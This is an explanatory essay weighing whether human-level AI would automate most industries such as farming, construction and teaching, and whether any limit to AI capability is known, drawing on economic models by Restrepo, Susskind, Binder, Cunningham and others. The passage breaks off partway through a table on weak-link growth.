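# Whether human-level AI would automate most industries, and whether any limit to AI capability is known

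## What is predicted, and what a limit to AI capability would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning new skills. The definition excludes physical skill. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI within about a decade. Two claims about AGI are easily confused. The first is that it would take over most production, including growing food, constructing buildings and teaching children. The second is that nobody has identified a level at which AI capability must stop increasing.

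Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a popular version of the automation claim in 2025. He told Jimmy Fallon on American television that "making things and moving things and growing food" would over time become "basically solved problems", according to Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"*. The Nightly ran the headline *Bill Gates: Within 10 years AI will replace doctors and teachers*.

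Neither claim implies the other. AI might level off slightly above human ability and still automate every farm and office. Or it might keep improving indefinitely at mathematics and software while people still lay bricks, because nobody makes a robot that does it cheaply enough.

### The automation claim is a conditional

The automation claim is that if AGI exists, it would do most of the work in most industries. A person can accept or reject this claim whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2090. News that AI is improving faster than expected is evidence about when AGI will arrive, but by itself it gives little support to the claim.

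The claim that AGI would automate most industries is stronger under some definitions of AGI than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. This makes the claim almost true by definition, because a system that could not do most of the work would not count as AGI. The claim is substantive only if the definition does not mention the economy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses such a definition, in which AGI performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

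Two gaps separate that definition from an automated economy, and the smaller is specialist skill. The median person cannot design a bridge or diagnose a diseased orchard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tests for the abilities of one well-educated person, and says that this is human-level AI, not AI at the level of a whole economy. Defenders of the automation claim can reasonably reply that a typical person can learn a trade, so a system that learns equally well could learn it too, and its owners could then copy the trained system as often as they liked. Genewein and colleagues count the ability to copy a system, including its memories, among the main advantages of digital minds over biological ones. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current systems already are.

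The larger gap is in physical ability, because *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a more recent framework, also measures AI against human cognition. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a different way of scoring the same sort of abilities, notes that a system could score 95% and still lack motor control, a sense of touch and the ability to find its way around a real place. An AGI could pass every such test and be unable to pick up a brick, so the conditional needs an extra premise to cover construction, either that capable and affordable robots already exist for the AGI to direct, or that the AGI would soon help to invent them. Genewein and colleagues put predictions about general robotics outside the scope of their report, so their definition doesn't supply either premise.

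Anyone who relies on AI to invent the missing robots quickly may be assuming *superintelligence*, an AI system that outperforms people, and large groups of experts, at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues say such a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The automation claim, as it stands, assumes only AGI.

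### From a task to an industry

A task is a single piece of work, such as estimating the timber for a roof. An occupation is a set of tasks that one worker does, and an industry combines many occupations with land, equipment and materials. Automating one task does not automate the occupation. Software that estimates timber gives a roofer more time for other work but does not replace the roofer. Machines take over an occupation only when they can do all of its tasks, or when employers can regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. Automating an industry requires this across occupations that have little in common.

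Construction is an example of an industry that mixes physical and desk work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 12.1 million people in the industry in 2025, of whom 7.1 million worked in the building and extraction trades. Another 2.6 million were in management, business and finance, and about 1.2 million were in professional, sales and office jobs. If an AGI with no body took over all of these desk jobs, it would automate about 31% of the industry's employment but none of the physical building work. Even this assumption is generous, because site managers spend part of the day walking the site.

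Surveys of AI researchers use two terms that correspond to the first two rungs of this ladder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues about both. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

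| Term | What it requires | Physical work? | Cheaper than people? | Actual use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | Level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence | Better than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | Depends on how one reads "virtually all" | No | No |
| HLMI | Machines can do every task | Yes | Yes | No |
| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation | Yes | Yes | No |
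| The automation claim | AGI does most work in most industries | Yes | In practice, yes | Yes |

HLMI and FAOL require far more than AGI. Their definitions also nearly coincide, since an occupation is made of tasks. Yet the researchers' combined forecasts give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They suggest, among other things, that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The RAND report, which discloses that language models drafted most of its text, makes the latter mistake. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

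### "Machines could do it" and "machines do it"

*Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and households once it is possible. Definitions of AGI generally concern capability. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, requires only that a system have the potential to substitute for human labour. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such frameworks, explains that requiring deployment would make the definition depend on laws, ethics and safety rules unrelated to the technology.

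Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists somewhere, then firms build it into widely used products, and then it measurably changes productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither precedent fits a robot bricklayer very well, because somebody has to manufacture, deliver and maintain it.

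Cost could also keep human-level AI from automating most industries. *From Checklists to Clusters* points out that a system might be generally intelligent and still be too expensive to run or too slow to deploy. Cost may not remain a barrier for work done on computers. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that held, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. The estimate doesn't include physical inputs such as motors, concrete and land.

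A society could also limit automation by choice. By August 2026 Gates was proposing "Human Reserved" jobs, which a society would leave to people even though machines could do them. He told Axios that, in an extreme version, the most he could imagine reserving at first was 40% of jobs (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). He still expected AI to be very bad for the job market. Gates accepts that machines could do the work and asks governments to stop them from doing all of it, so his proposal makes sense only if AI's capability is distinguished from its use.

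### Three meanings of "limit"

The claim that nobody knows of a limit to AI runs into a similar problem, because "limit" can mean at least three things.

A *limit in principle* is a bound set by logic, mathematics or physics that no system can pass. The halting problem is a standard example. No program, however much computing power it has, can correctly tell for every possible program and input whether that program will eventually stop. So limits to AI certainly exist, and Genewein and colleagues list several more, from the speed of light to the minimum energy needed to erase information. But these limits are little help in judging whether AI could do a particular job. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is not easy to tell from their list whether even a superintelligence could "cure" ageing. The list is even less help with farming or bricklaying, because people already do both and are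 subject to the same physics.

A *limit of a method* is a level that one way of building AI cannot pass, though another way might. For example, a chess program might examine every possible line of play. If each position offers thirty legal moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by thirty, so a computer ten times as fast gains less than one extra move. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of brute force fails in chess and in nearly every other realistic problem. Chess programs became superhuman with the help of faster computers and better search, which skipped lines of play that could not change the choice of move and scored positions by rules of thumb instead of playing every game out to the end. Someone who had seen only the brute-force programs could have correctly identified their limit but wrongly concluded that it applied to all chess programs.

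A *measured limit* is a level at which performance on sound tests stops rising even though the inputs keep growing. For example, skilled people might score 95% on a test of reading building plans, while three generations of AI, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, all score 70%. If independent checkers found no errors in the answer key, 70% would be a measured limit. The result would not show whether the cause was the method or something more fundamental. Scores that level off near 100% would not qualify, because the test would have no questions hard enough to show further improvement.

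A limit to AI capability could exist even if none has been measured, because early data can fit a low ceiling, a high one or none almost equally well. Suppose a capability *y* grows along an S-curve with a ceiling *L*, at the rate *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *k* is the rate it would have with no ceiling. When *y* is 1, the growth rate is 0.99*k* with a ceiling of 100 and 0.999*k* with a ceiling of 1,000. Ordinary measurement error would hide this difference of less than 1%. When *y* reaches 50, the rates are 0.5*k* and 0.95*k*, and the curves are easy to tell apart.

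If systems have improved throughout the range that a sound test covers, there is no ceiling within that range for that kind of task. Claims about higher capability have to rest on theory or analogy. For example, Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence because of the advantages that digital systems gain with more computing power.

### Where the leading systems stood in late 2026

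By then, the most advanced systems were doing some work that would be remarkable from any person, almost all of it on a computer. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of runs. They also cite systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own reports, and some of the work was possible only at great expense. The same systems were still weak at learning continually from experience, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that current methods need additions before they yield AGI. Under the cognitive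 definition, these systems were not yet general enough to count as AGI, although they were well above a typical person at some tasks.

### Three industries as test cases

Food production, construction and teaching pose different problems for the claim that human-level AI would automate most industries. A farm machine works outdoors, in mud and changing light, and handles living things that vary and bruise. Many crops also give only one harvest a year, and a faster computer would not shorten the growing season. Construction sites change from day to day, and a solution for one site may not fit the next. Installing the electrical wiring in a new home, one of the tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about, requires both thinking and reaching into awkward spaces. Teaching depends much less on the body, so an AGI confined to a screen could do a large part of it, but it might lack the relationship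 through which a teacher gets a bored or frightened child to make an effort.

Agriculture, construction and education together account for somewhat under a fifth of US employment, at about 1.4%, 7.4% and 8.9% respectively. These shares are based on annual figures for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which reported that construction made up 7.5% of employment outside agriculture and educational services 9.0%, and that agriculture and related work employed another 2.2 million people. Education here means the whole industry, including school cooks and administrators.

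The American figure for farming is a poor guide to the world. Agriculture employed only about 10% of American workers in 1955, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, so most of the shift out of farm work there happened long before modern AI. Worldwide, agriculture, forestry and fishing employed 916 million people in 2023, or 26.1% of all workers, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A robot that pays for itself on a large American farm may not do so on a smallholding where labour costs almost nothing.

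Teaching also raises a problem with the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, which both exclude whatever a human does better simply by being human. If a person's attention is part of what helps a pupil, the definitions exclude that part of teaching, so every occupation could count as fully automatable while schools still employed teachers.

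## The case that human-level AI would take over most industries

Most people who expect AGI to automate most industries argue from cost. A company with one AI that can do a job can run thousands of copies of it. The copies get cheaper each year, and employers who keep paying people lose business to those who use AI. The argument is easy to follow for accountancy, but farms and building sites also need something to do the physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to extend the argument to that work. Binder assumes an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, with no superintelligence and no other new technology.

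### From desk work to physical work

Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. He thinks the machinery is the easier part. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines did skilled work much earlier when people controlled them. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

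The amputees show that a crude hand is enough if its controller is as good as a human brain. AGI may not be that good a controller. An AI could write, plan and calculate as well as a typical person, and so count as AGI, but still react too slowly to steady a slipping pipe. Binder avoids this problem by requiring his AGI to do *every* remote job, a stricter requirement than matching the median person on most cognitive tasks.

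Binder expects machine labour to be cheap. A humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. AI already costs far less than people for jobs such as transcription and routine translation. Even if the first AGI cost as much as a worker, Binder expects it to cost a fraction of that within a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, which would cut the cost of a $30-an-hour AI to $7.50 an hour in a year.

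Competition would make it harder for governments to keep robots out. Binder argues that if one American state banned them, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and that if China used them and the United States did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. This pressure is strongest for goods that can be traded between places. A country that keeps robots off its farms can still import food grown by robots elsewhere, and its farmers would have to compete with those imports. Schools and house-builders mostly compete with others under the same rules, so a government could reserve those jobs for people for a long time if voters accepted more expensive schools and houses.

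### Susskind's task encroachment

The economist Daniel Susskind reaches a similar conclusion without assuming AGI. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, describes automation as *task encroachment*, in which machines gradually take over more of the tasks that people once did. He distrusts anyone who draws a firm line around the tasks that will stay human, because economists have already drawn one in the wrong place. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could do "routine" tasks, meaning tasks whose rules a person can spell out, and would struggle with the rest. Medical diagnosis seemed safe, since doctors can't fully explain how they do it. Then a system at Stanford University learned to recognise cancerous freckles as accurately as 21 leading dermatologists. It found patterns in 129,450 past cases, and nobody had to write down the rules. (Susskind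 adds in a footnote that it may partly have learned to spot rulers, because doctors tend to measure the freckles that worry them.)

Economists usually reply that automation creates work as well as destroying it. People become more productive at the tasks machines can't do, richer customers buy more, and new industries appear, as healthcare and finance did while farm jobs disappeared. Susskind accepts this as history but rejects what he calls the *superiority assumption*, that people will be the best choice for whatever new tasks arise. A candle-maker today might work twice as fast as one in 1700, but this doesn't affect hiring because a machine makes candles for less. Similarly, higher demand for houses creates jobs for bricklayers only as long as bricklayers are cheaper than the machines that could replace them.

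Some economic models explicitly include the assumption. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, displaced workers become cheaper, so firms have a reason to invent complex new tasks for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this is why people will not be replaced as horses were, since horses could only pull heavy loads. Susskind asks why the same incentive did not lead to new work for horses. They became cheap too, but nobody found new work for them on a similar scale because engines had overtaken them at everything useful they could do.

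The comparison with horses shows that being cheap is not enough to keep a worker employed. Whether people end up in the same position depends on how much machines can eventually do, and the comparison gives no evidence about that. The effects in the data Susskind cites are modest. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007 each extra industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Displacement outweighed the new demand for labour, though the study covered only one kind of machine.

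Susskind expects some tasks to stay with people because automating them proves impossible, unprofitable or unwelcome. But he worries that no economic law guarantees enough demand for those tasks to keep everyone in decently paid work. In an earlier formal version of the argument, *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017), a type of machine he calls "advanced capital" displaces people from one task after another, and wages decline steadily to zero.

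### Restrepo's model of an economy with abundant computing power

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes a stronger assumption about machines and reaches a milder conclusion about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, supposes that AGI makes it possible to do every kind of work with enough computing power, or *compute*, and that compute grows without limit. The amount of a task that gets done is

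X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. AGI, in this model, means that α is finite for every task. Restrepo covers physical work by treating Q as a bundle of compute and energy that can also run machinery, so capable robots enter by assumption.

He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is necessary for continued economic growth. As the economy grows, either the quantity of this work rises too or its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, logistics and science, so farming and construction are largely bottleneck work, at least as far as they meet basic needs. *Accessory* work can stay at a fixed quantity and a bounded price while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests arts and crafts, live performance, fine dining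 and possibly academic economics as examples. He does not list teaching under either kind.

Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do every bottleneck task, although people may do some of that work alongside them. This seems to contradict the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that both sides gain if each specialises, even when one is better at everything. Restrepo answers that the number of people is limited and compute is not. If machines did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's output stayed fixed and limited the total. Moving some compute to the people's tasks would then raise total output. Only accessory work can stay entirely with people, because the economy can grow without more of it.

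A small example shows how this changes the economy. Suppose output equals the square root of X₁ × X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of two tasks performed, so producing anything requires both. There are 100 workers and 10,000 units of compute, and α is 1 for both tasks.

| | Output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do both tasks, with no compute | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
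| Compute does one task, people do the other | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Compute can do both tasks | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |

In the middle row, output is the square root of compute times labour, √(10,000 × 100). Workers are scarce and essential, and their wages are high. Doubling the compute raises output by only 41%, since the human half of the work stays the same. In the bottom row, output is half the sum of compute and labour, (10,000 + 100)/2. A worker is worth one unit of compute, and doubling the compute nearly doubles output. This is why Restrepo concludes that growth would follow the growth of compute. People still add to output, but the amount they add stays fixed as the total grows.

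The same reasoning implies a cap on wages. If the compute and machinery that match a bricklayer's work for a year cost $12,000, no employer has a reason to pay a bricklayer more than that. The bricklayer can still find a job, because compute is scarce and hiring a person frees some of it for other uses, so wages in this model don't fall to zero, unlike in Susskind's. The same cap applies to accessory work, because if it paid more than the cost of the compute that could replace it, someone would automate it.

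Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI. This offers limited reassurance, because he compares them with wages in an economy with no compute at all. In the example, that economy is the top row, and wages only return to its level. Workers in the middle row, who resemble present-day workers with powerful computers, lose nine-tenths of their pay. Restrepo acknowledges that if firms have plenty of compute and are only waiting for AI to become good enough, people in the last unautomated jobs earn large premiums, and then their wages drop suddenly when those jobs are automated. If compute is the scarce input, the decline is gradual, and total wages don't fall during the transition. His proof about total wages also fails if people and machines need the same finite resource, such as land.

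If AI can do research too, growth is faster. In Restrepo's formula, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a β of 2, output grows one and a half times as fast as compute. Growth stays steady unless compute itself grows explosively.

Restrepo's results describe a distant limit. By his figures, a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the economy's computers perform about 10²¹, according to a 2023 estimate, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. Other estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower, but the model gives no date for reaching the limit under any of them, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and does not address who builds the chips, power stations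 and robots.

### An economy of machines that build machines

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast an economy could reproduce itself if data-centre computing and robots replaced all human labour and production methods otherwise stayed the same. It uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other.

The principle is simple for an economy that makes only one thing. If each machine builds 0.7 of a new machine a year and 0.1 of a machine wears out, the stock grows by 60% a year. For many industries, the calculation is

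x = Mx + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, Mx is the materials the industries use up, Dx is the replacements for equipment that wears out, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. The unknowns are g and the mix of industries x that keeps everything in proportion. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate.

With factories running their present hours and all output reinvested, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.56 a year, so output doubles every 1.2 years. The mix of output changes a great deal:

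| Sector | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing sectors grow from about a tenth of output to over 60%, while consumer goods and most services shrink. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would change too. But the table still shows that machines would have to take over construction, machining and assembly before this kind of growth could happen, whether or not they could also replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that office work would be automated first, because cognitive tasks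 are easier to automate. AI would then direct human workers until robot factories could run without them.

The analysis doesn't establish that AGI would automate most industries, because output could double every year or two in an economy where people still did all the teaching. It also assumes full automation and works out the consequences, so it can't be evidence that full automation is possible. Binder accepts this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

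The growth figure is also sensitive to his assumptions. In Binder's own table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, although his essay says it would not affect growth significantly. When he allows for costlier mining and energy, construction delays and some consumption, the growth rate at present working hours falls to 0.23 a year, a doubling time of about three years. Running plants around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, shortens that to 2.2 years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change to suit machines, and his central estimate there is a doubling time of four to eight months before allowing for consumption. Even doubling every three years would be several times faster than the growth of any modern economy at the technological frontier.

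An economy also could not switch over at once. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to begin growing at the maximum rate. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. One reader objected that advanced chips could delay the whole expansion, because the industry that makes them is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but conceded that he had not investigated the point in detail and that one of his broader sectors might hide a bottleneck.

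### How quickly a robot would pay for itself

Investors would pay for this only if robots were profitable, and Binder calculates that they would be. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, which is just under six weeks if it works around the clock.

The payback time in weeks is the robot's price divided by the weekly saving. The weekly saving is the number of hours the robot works, times $30, times its hourly output as a share of a person's, minus weekly maintenance. Maintenance, where the table includes it, is set at a fifth of the purchase price per year.

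| Hours worked per week | Share of a person's hourly output | Maintenance per year | Payback time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 168 | 100% | None | 6 weeks |
| 101 (60% uptime) | 100% | None | 10 weeks |
| 101 | 50% | None | 20 weeks |
| 101 | 50% | $6,000 | 21 weeks |
| 40 (one shift) | 50% | $6,000 | 62 weeks |
| 40 | 25% | $6,000 | About 3 years |

Maintenance hardly affects how quickly a robot pays for itself, as long as the robot is busy. Idle time and slow work matter far more. A warehouse can use a robot overnight, but a roofing firm probably can't, and a harvesting robot sits idle for most of the year. Even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, where a robot takes 62 weeks to pay for itself, many firms would still buy one, provided it could do the job at all.

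The $30,000 covers only the robot's body. Binder puts an installed AI server at about $425,000 and estimates that it could do the thinking of around 30 human brains at once, which adds about $14,000 per robot and raises the payback time to nearly nine weeks. However, this depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If a robot needed 100 times the central estimate, its share of the servers would cost about $1.4 million, and the robot would take more than five years to pay for itself.

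Both prices would also change once firms began buying many robots. Binder expects a boom in which investors outbid each other for machinery, so early robots might cost well over $30,000. Later, if Restrepo is right, competition from machines would push wages down towards the cost of the machines, and each new robot would save its owner less than $30 an hour. The six-week figure therefore applies best to a short period when robots have become cheap but wages have not yet adjusted.

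### Whether slow adoption would hold back growth

New technologies usually take decades to spread, and many economists expect the same of AI. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft essay, the economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at OpenAI, argues that growth would not stay modest even if adoption were slow. He defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million human-equivalent AIs, roughly the number of top-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, and assumes that the number of AIs doubles every year. In this scenario, potential output soon doubles every year too.

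Now suppose that adoption is very slow, and the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate at which closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. Because potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times the starting level (2⁵ = 32), and the gap is about 31 times the original economy. Closing 3.5% of that gap would add more than the economy's entire starting output in a single year (3.5% of 31 is 1.085).

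Calculated year by year, growth is 3.5%, 10%, 21%, 37% and 56%, which makes the economy almost three times its original size after five years. The first year would look ordinary, so a year or two of modest growth after AGI arrives would not refute Cunningham.

Cunningham's starting assumption that potential output doubles each year is probably too fast. In the standard formula he uses, with two-thirds of income going to labour, doubling the workforce raises output by 59% if the amount of equipment stays the same. (Cunningham says a third, which understates his own case.) Potential output doubles each year only if factories, vehicles and power stations double as well, and Binder's analysis suggests that this would take several years to begin. With no new equipment, potential output would reach ten times its starting level after five years and 32 times after seven and a half. That would delay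 Cunningham's result by a couple of years but not overturn it.

The adoption rule is a more serious weakness. Cunningham assumes that an economy closes a fixed percentage of the gap each year, however large the gap becomes. The 20-year figure comes from his reading of past technologies, whose potential did not double every year. If builders, electricians and regulators could convert only a certain number of sites a year, a larger gap would not make them work faster, and growth would stay much lower. Cunningham could reply that AGI would do the building and electrical work, and that bigger profits would draw in more effort. That may well be true, but it assumes that machines can already install other machines.

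### Whether AI and human labour are interchangeable

Cunningham treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, and most of his replies to critics depend on this. Some economists expect that a few tasks AI cannot do would hold everything else back. He answers that a world with such tasks has not reached AGI yet. That is correct, but only because his definition of AGI, like RAND's, settles the question in advance. His growth figures would not apply to an AI that met a cognitive definition of AGI but couldn't wire a house.

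AI can substitute for human workers even if tasks cannot substitute for each other. In the two-task example above, an AI can replace a person at either task, but no amount of one task makes up for a lack of the other. Jones and Tonetti's model of automation assumes that every task is essential in this way, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Restrepo's model also allows for essential tasks. The two models predict different futures because Restrepo assumes that enough compute can eventually do every task. A single essential task that compute could never do would break the link between compute and growth.

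Binder argues that production could still grow greatly if AI could not at first automate a few tasks. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 can move into it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. He thinks someone will probably have automated the remaining task by then. The arithmetic is right if the released workers can do the job, which is more plausible for plugging in cables than for surgery. The argument weakens quickly as the number of tasks that people must do grows. If they must do one task in four, production can grow only fourfold. Even a 20-fold expansion takes little more than four years if production doubles every year, which is a short time to automate a task that nobody has yet managed to automate.

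For work that depends on human warmth, Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for any shortfall. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a human one. Some people might, even if they could not tell the two apart, because they want another person's attention, which no amount of compute can supply. Cunningham considers this possibility for teachers and therapists, and replies that people have spent 200 years giving up human-made goods for machine-made ones, replacing the local tailor with factory clothes and the local musician with recorded music. He adds that a lasting taste for human service would affect how much income goes to workers, but the output of everything else would keep doubling. This is a good reply about growth, but if parents keep paying for human teachers, schools will keep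 employing them, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

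## The case that automation would stay partial or slow

Economists can doubt that AGI would quickly automate most industries without assuming that AI will stay weak. Production also needs inputs other than intelligence, and adding more of one input does little when the others are scarce. For example, a builder with only four bricklayers can't build houses much faster by getting a thousand excellent plans. Other critics expect hospitals, schools and building firms to take decades to reorganise around AI, however capable it becomes.

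### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025), an AI researcher and an economist, divide production into two sectors. Intelligence work is anything a person could do remotely. Physical work has to happen in a particular place, so it includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as bricklaying. In their model, output levels off even if AI takes over every intelligence task.

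It levels off because of how the two sectors combine:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is physical output, I is intelligence output, and τ is the weight on physical output. The exponent ρ determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Enough intelligence can make up for a shortage of physical work if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the two are complements and the scarcer one limits output.

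Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes Y = 2PI/(P + I). In the table, physical output stays at 1 while intelligence rises. The last column assumes that each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output.

| Intelligence | Output | Share of income going to intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
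| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The first doubling of intelligence adds a third to output, but raising intelligence from 100 to 200 times its starting level adds only half a per cent. Output never more than doubles, because there is a physical limit to how well trucks, ovens and classrooms can work. Kording and Marinescu give the example of food, which takes a cook and a recipe, and say they know of no recipe that makes eating dramatically more enjoyable.

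They treat physical output as fixed because it grows so much more slowly than AI. They say the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The price of the average industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. They cite a 2021 report for this, so the last few years must be a projection. The capital used in the American economy grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024.

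For jobs, the model predicts almost the opposite of the automation claim. As AI takes over desk work, people move into physical work, so if AGI arrived before cheap robots, a larger share of workers would work on building sites and in classrooms. In the baseline simulation, wages rise while AI makes physical workers more productive, then fall as displaced desk workers crowd into the same jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling.

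Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation sets σ, which measures how easily intelligence replaces physical work, at 0.6 and the weight on physical work at 0.2. If the two sectors start out equal, those settings cap output at about 11 times its starting level, so an economy could grow several times over before it neared the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu chose the 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in wages. They took the 0.6 from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American factories, because nobody has directly measured σ for intelligence and physical work.

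Kording and Marinescu's evidence that returns to intelligence diminish is suggestive at best. Computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth even at their peak, although computing power was growing exponentially. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and American surveys from 2024 estimated the saving at 1.4% across the whole workforce. But weak software would produce the same small gains as diminishing returns, and the chatbots of 2024 could do much less than an AGI. Kording and Marinescu also point out that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful. However, Cunningham predicts rapid growth from adding millions of workers of ordinary ability, and the IQ evidence has little bearing on that.

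### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same idea to every task in the economy. It calls the scarce tasks that limit total output *weak links*.

A factory trial shows the effect on a small scale. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over cable insertion and soldering on a motor production line, and estimates that it raised the output of that stage by 81–99%. But the time for the whole process fell only from 3,197 seconds per motor to about 3,045, so total output rose by about 5%. Even a robot that did the stage instantly would have raised total output by only 11%.

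Jones and Tonetti work out how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the two-sector example, s and σ are both one half, so by this formula output can at most double. The next table applies the formula to software (about 2% of American GDP), cognitive work (which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP), and 95% of the economy.

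| Work done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
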